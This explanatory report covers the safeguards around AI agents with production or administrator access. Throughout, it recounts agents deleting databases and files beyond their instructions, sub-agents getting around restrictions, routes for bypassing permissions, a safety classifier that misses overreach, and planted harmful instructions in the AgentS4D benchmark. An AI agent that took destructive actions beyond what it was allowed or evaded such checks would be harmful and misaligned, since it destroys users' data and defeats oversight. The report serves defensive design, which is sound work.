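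The number of incidents is unreliable too, because a tally built from the first headlines can include claims that are later denied. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a claim that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the claim as disputed on the same day. The broadcaster, TV4, then denied it, as *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported. TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, and postponed the premiere to 2027, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). TV4 has an interest in how the story is told, but no better evidence that an agent was responsible has appeared.

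Incident databases carry over such problems from press coverage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss", which was Crane's position before Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page groups five reports of Replit's deletion under one incident, so counting reports instead of incidents would count the deletion five times.

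Some tallies also include damage that has little to do with production credentials. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that deletes a folder without checking for junctions can also delete the contents of the folders they link to. The developer lost work, but no public service went down.

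*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey which suggests that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI-written code. Like the Uptime Institute's 92% for human error, this is a share of organisations, not of outages. People may also have reviewed and released the AI-written code themselves.

Incidents in which an agent caused damage by following instructions are probably missing from all these lists. If an engineer tells an agent to delete the wrong server and it does, the company has little reason to report an AI incident, since the engineer could have typed the command themselves. Incidents in which an agent exceeded its instructions are more newsworthy, so the published cases cannot show which kind is more common.

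## Which safeguards should surround an AI agent with administrator access?

An AI agent that follows every authorised instruction will delete the wrong server if an engineer asks it to. Obedience helps prevent agents from exceeding their instructions, as they did at Replit and PocketOS, but it doesn't protect against the operator's own errors. Amazon's removal tool carried out an operator's mistaken command in 2017.

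If one request in 1,000 is wrong, and an agent turns one correct request in 1,000 into a wrong command, about two commands in 1,000 will be wrong. A perfectly obedient and accurate agent would only halve that figure, because the remaining errors come from the people giving the instructions.

An agent can also question a request, but pressure makes it less careful. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six models through 210 simulated workplace tasks with different supervisor messages. One supervisor was supportive and stressed approvals and reversible steps, while another demanded immediate progress and asked the agent to act before checking. Agents carried out destructive operations 45.9 percentage points more often under the demanding supervisor than under the supportive one, and the rate rose in all six models. When other agents in the simulation urged caution, the rate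 under the demanding supervisor fell by only 8.8 points.

The comparison is between encouragement and pressure, so pressure alone may account for only part of the gap. The tasks also contained deliberate hazards, so the result is not a rate for ordinary work. It is still a reason for caution during outages, when hurried operators are probably more likely to give a wrong instruction and to press the agent to carry it out.

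### What the agent can check and what the tool must enforce

| Check | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: does the command serve the request? | Agent | The tool receives the command but not the conversation behind it |
| Context: is anything unusual happening? | Agent | The evidence may be in logs and messages that no fixed rule covers |
| Ambiguity: could the request mean two things? | Agent | Only the person can settle it, so the agent has to ask |
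| Limits on size and speed | Tool | It can count the commands of every person and agent |
| Permissions | Tool | It can reject a forbidden command whatever the agent believes |
| Reversibility | Tool | It can delay erasure even when everyone thinks the deletion is right |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes ambiguous requests from the company's incident log. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent went to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Asking the user would have resolved the ambiguity in both cases.

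Auto mode adds a second model, a classifier, that reviews risky commands in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve a bad command. In tests before the March 2026 launch, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

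In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Consent depends on purpose and context, which a model can judge better than a fixed rule can. But models sometimes judge consent wrongly, so the tool needs limits that apply even when the agent and the classifier both judge a command acceptable.

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organisations and surveyed another 80. In the survey, 80.8% rated it effective to enforce constraints on high-risk actions outside the prompt, for example by intercepting commands, restricting access or requiring human authorisation. This figure reflects practitioners' opinions, and the survey did not measure whether such controls prevent outages. One interviewee described an agent that started several thousand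 sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. Restricted permissions on that directory would have still applied after the sub-agents lost track of their instructions. However, Lyu and colleagues also report that agents sometimes got around restrictions.

### Identity, credentials and access

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that an agent's authority, not its instructions, determines how much damage it can do. A warning in the prompt doesn't change what the agent's credentials let it reach. Jarmak recommends narrowing that reach, but acknowledges that the evidence for doing so consists of incident reports and single organisations' accounts, with no controlled comparison.

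The first step is to give the agent an identity separate from the user's. Administrators can then tell the agent's commands from the user's in the logs, and can cut off the agent without locking out the user. The agent can also have narrower permissions than the user, whereas Kiro had the engineer's own permissions, according to the Financial Times.

Giving the agent a separate identity creates a new risk if it has more authority than its users, because a junior employee could ask it to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Jarmak avoids this in a data-access service by running each request under the caller's identity and blocking changes. A system with separate identities can get the same protection by allowing an action only if both the agent and the person have permission for it.

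Short-lived credentials narrow the agent's authority further, to one task. They could work like this:

1. The agent identifies itself to a credential service and names an action and a target, such as restarting billing server 14.
2. The service checks the permissions of the agent and of the person who made the request.
3. It issues a token for that action on that server, valid for ten minutes.
4. The server checks the token and rejects any other command.

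A token's narrow scope matters more than its short life. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a similar deletion could finish before a ten-minute token expires, but a token that allowed only changes to web domains could not have deleted the database. Expiry helps if another agent later finds the old token in a file.

Between such tasks, the agent should have read-only access. In Jarmak's example, an agent investigating a failed software release can read the settings and logs, compare the running version with the expected one, and propose a return to the earlier version, but it needs separate permission to make the change. Too little read access is also a problem, because the agent then makes decisions with incomplete information. But an agent can reveal anything it can read, so secrets and customer data need their own restrictions.

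Test and live systems should be in separate accounts, with no credential that works in both. An agent that confuses the two will then get an error instead of deleting live data. An instruction to leave live systems alone cannot guarantee this. The agent's credentials also should not let it delete backups or shorten how long the company keeps them.

An agent can bypass all these restrictions indirectly. If it cannot delete a backup, it may still be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the access policy, or ask another program with wider powers to delete it. Jarmak therefore recommends tracing every such route and then testing the restrictions. The tests should confirm that the agent's ordinary identity cannot make a forbidden change, and that its temporary identity can perform the permitted action but not similar destructive ones. Engineers need to repeat the tests whenever a role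 or tool changes.

There is no settled standard for these safeguards. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues circulated a draft concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives deploying code to production as an example of what agents can do. The institute has published a summary of the first comments and is still inviting more.

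### A server-removal tool for an agent

Take the invented service with 1,000 servers, which needs 700 at busy times. Its owners want an agent to retire old billing servers. They could give it administrator access and a list of rules to follow, or they could give it one tool that enforces the rules:

| Part of the tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | The billing pool only, up to 20 servers listed by name, and the number of a ticket that a person opened |
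| Target check | Every server must be in that pool and carry no live traffic |
| Rate | At most 20 servers an hour, counting removals by every person and agent |
| Floor | At least 800 servers must remain in service |
| Approval | A person must approve any removal that takes a ticket's total above five |
| Reversal | The tool switches servers off for seven days before erasing them |
| Log | The person, agent, ticket, server names, result of each check, approver and outcome |

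The agent uses the tool in two steps. It first asks for a plan, which changes nothing. The tool runs the checks and returns the list of servers, the capacity that would remain and a plan number. If the plan needs approval, a person sees the same list. The agent then asks the tool to apply the plan with that number. The agent cannot change the list at this stage, so the tool removes exactly the servers the person approved. The tool repeats its checks just before acting and rejects the plan if anything relevant has changed.

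These rules would deal with several kinds of error:

| What the agent requests | What happens |
|---|---|
| 500 servers instead of 5 | The tool rejects the request because it lists more than 20 |
| 100 requests for 5 servers each, on one ticket | The first goes ahead and the second waits for approval |
| The same requests on 100 tickets | Four go ahead each hour, and the floor stops them after ten hours |
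| Five servers from the index pool | The tool rejects them because they are in the wrong pool |
| Five idle billing servers, but the wrong ones | The tool switches them off, and engineers have a week to switch them back on |

The second and third requests show why the approval rule must count the total removed under a ticket and why the agent must not open its own tickets. Otherwise the agent could split a large removal into pieces too small to need approval, perhaps without meaning to avoid the rule. In the last case every automatic check passes, so the outcome depends on whether the agent understands the task and on the delay before erasure.

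The tool protects the service only if the agent has no other way to remove servers. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system with this limitation at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where agents help run scientific instruments. One of the agents' tools sends commands to a server that has a single slot for operations that move hardware. During a scan, the agent can still read a motor's position, but the server refuses a command to move the motor because the scan occupies the slot.

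The server cannot block a command that reaches the motor another way, such as from a second program or a person working by hand. The tool also has no approval step. Its designers left that to the software that runs the agent, so if that software has none, the agent can move hardware without review. Anyone adopting such a tool needs to know which protections it lacks.

Du and colleagues recommend building physical limits into the tool or the equipment, restricting how fast an agent can send commands, and letting a human operator take over immediately. They also prefer tools that perform a whole procedure, such as taking an image at a given place, over separate controls for motors, shutters and detectors, which give the agent more steps to get wrong. Their advice comes from working systems, but their paper does not measure how many errors these limits prevent.

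### Speed, copies and habit

Agents make some familiar safeguards less useful. GitLab's engineer could stop the deletion by hand, but an agent can issue a long series of commands before anyone looks at the screen, so the tool itself has to delay them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which the company's cluster runs programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

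One person can also run many agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them only when necessary. If each agent has its own limit of 20 removals an hour, 30 agents can remove 600 servers in that time, so a limit has to cover all the agents together. The invented service would be left with 400 servers. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake when they read the same outdated document, much as Facebook's name servers all failed together.

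The main weakness of human approval is the number of requests. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which suggests that many found the prompts a nuisance.

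An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful:

| | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Classifier | 937 (89%) |
| Both | 137 |
| Either one | 943 (about 90%) |

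Using the testers alongside the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also became less attentive over time, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own systems and had little to lose, so engineers responsible for a real database might do better. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. Even so, the decline within sessions fits evidence from doctors' software that frequent, uninformative alerts lose their effect.

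Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections may have been about how to write a program rather than about danger, but they show that people read plans. A single approval for a fixed list of servers is therefore likely to get more attention than 20 approvals for one server each. A single approval also fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

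### Unsafe but complete

An operator who checks only whether an agent finished its task can miss serious damage. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) made 328 dangerous versions of 76 office-style tasks by planting harmful instructions in places such as files, web pages and stored memories. They ran each version on 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents behaved unsafely in 68.0% of the 6,560 runs. In 66.22% of all runs, they behaved unsafely and also completed the task.

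A simulated attacker had planted a hazard in every task, so these figures do not estimate how often agents cause accidents at work. Zhou and colleagues also counted forbidden attempts as unsafe, even when they caused no harm. Task completion and safety still need separate checks in production. The results varied with both the harness and the model, so a company should test the exact combination it plans to use.

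*OSGuard* (2026) found the same problem in a smaller test. On tasks with added safety constraints, agents reached the goal but broke at least one constraint in 37.8% of runs. They did worst on tasks where they could destroy data by overwriting or deleting it. Adding a guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded.

For the server-removal tool, a completion check would confirm that five servers had been removed. A safety check would also verify that they were the right five, that nothing else had changed, and that users' requests were still succeeding.

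### The case for wider autonomy

Agents can repair some faults much faster than people can. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, by Malik (2026) of Microsoft Azure Networking, describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. One agent classifies the problem, another plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. Before each repair, the system works out which customers a failure would affect, checks whether enough spare equipment is available and saves each device's settings. It blocks actions above a set blast radius and refers them to a person. If a repair fails its checks, the system restores the saved settings.

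Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood failures without help and cut repair times from hours to minutes. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary action, and none of those actions affected customers. On-call engineers had fewer routine incidents to handle and more time for unfamiliar ones.

These are strong results, but they come from a single author who works for the operator and does not give the number of incidents. If the agents made 10,000 repairs a year, a rate just under 5% would mean almost 500 unnecessary actions. The speed comparison may overstate the agents' advantage if they handled easier incidents than the engineers did. Malik says that new kinds of failure and those spanning several systems still need people.

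Restricting an agent too heavily also has drawbacks. Engineers who have to approve every command may turn off the approval prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. One practitioner interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said everyone knew this kind of work was dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

### The case for narrow access

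The argument for narrow access is that it limits the damage a serious error can do. Suppose an agent prevents one hour of disruption with each repair and makes a serious error once in 10,000 repairs. It reduces disruption on average only if a serious error causes less than 10,000 hours of it. An error by an agent that can affect only one device will probably stay below that limit, but an error by one that can affect every customer at once could exceed it in minutes if the hours are counted for each customer.

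A company can set an agent's autonomy and access separately. Malik's system lets the agent act without asking for approval but limits what its actions can affect. Giving an agent broad access and requiring constant approval is weaker, because it relies on people to notice the one bad command among hundreds.

Access is harder to narrow when a service offers only broad permissions. Jarmak suggests putting a more restrictive tool in front of the service or running the agent where damage does not matter. If neither is possible, a person has to approve each destructive command.

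### Extending authority step by step

Malik describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only gives advice. At the next three levels, it carries out repairs that a person has approved, then repairs that a person reviews afterwards, then approved kinds of repair with no human involvement. At the highest level, it can refine its own procedures. An agent moves up after a sustained period of good results, judged by its success rate, repair time, unnecessary actions, reversals and how often people overrule it. If failures of one kind rise too far, the system automatically reduces the agent's authority for that kind.

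Jarmak also argues for deciding separately whether an agent can safely perform each type of action. Hundreds of successful restarts are not evidence about whether it can safely replace passwords or delete data. A change of model, instructions or tools also calls for a new decision, because the earlier record is of a different system.

A high approval rate is poor evidence that an agent should get more authority, because reviewers could be approving requests without reading them. Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to extend an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its requests without changes, and notes that no measurement supports this threshold. Claude Code's users already approve 97% of prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

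Better evidence would come from a record of every action the agent proposed, what people changed or rejected, and what happened afterwards. A restart that runs without an error counts as a success only if the service is healthy again. Engineers can insert known bad requests, as Anthropic did, to measure how many the reviewers and automatic checks catch. They should also disable parts of the safeguards in a test system, because Jarmak found that a missing component in one approval queue let commands run without approval.

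The number of trials matters as much as the success rate. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks with no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level:

| Tasks without a serious error | Error rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

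An agent that restarts servers all day can collect 30,000 examples of that action within months, but a company that deletes a production database twice a year would need 15,000 years. Jarmak recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions with a large blast radius, however well the agent has performed on other tasks.
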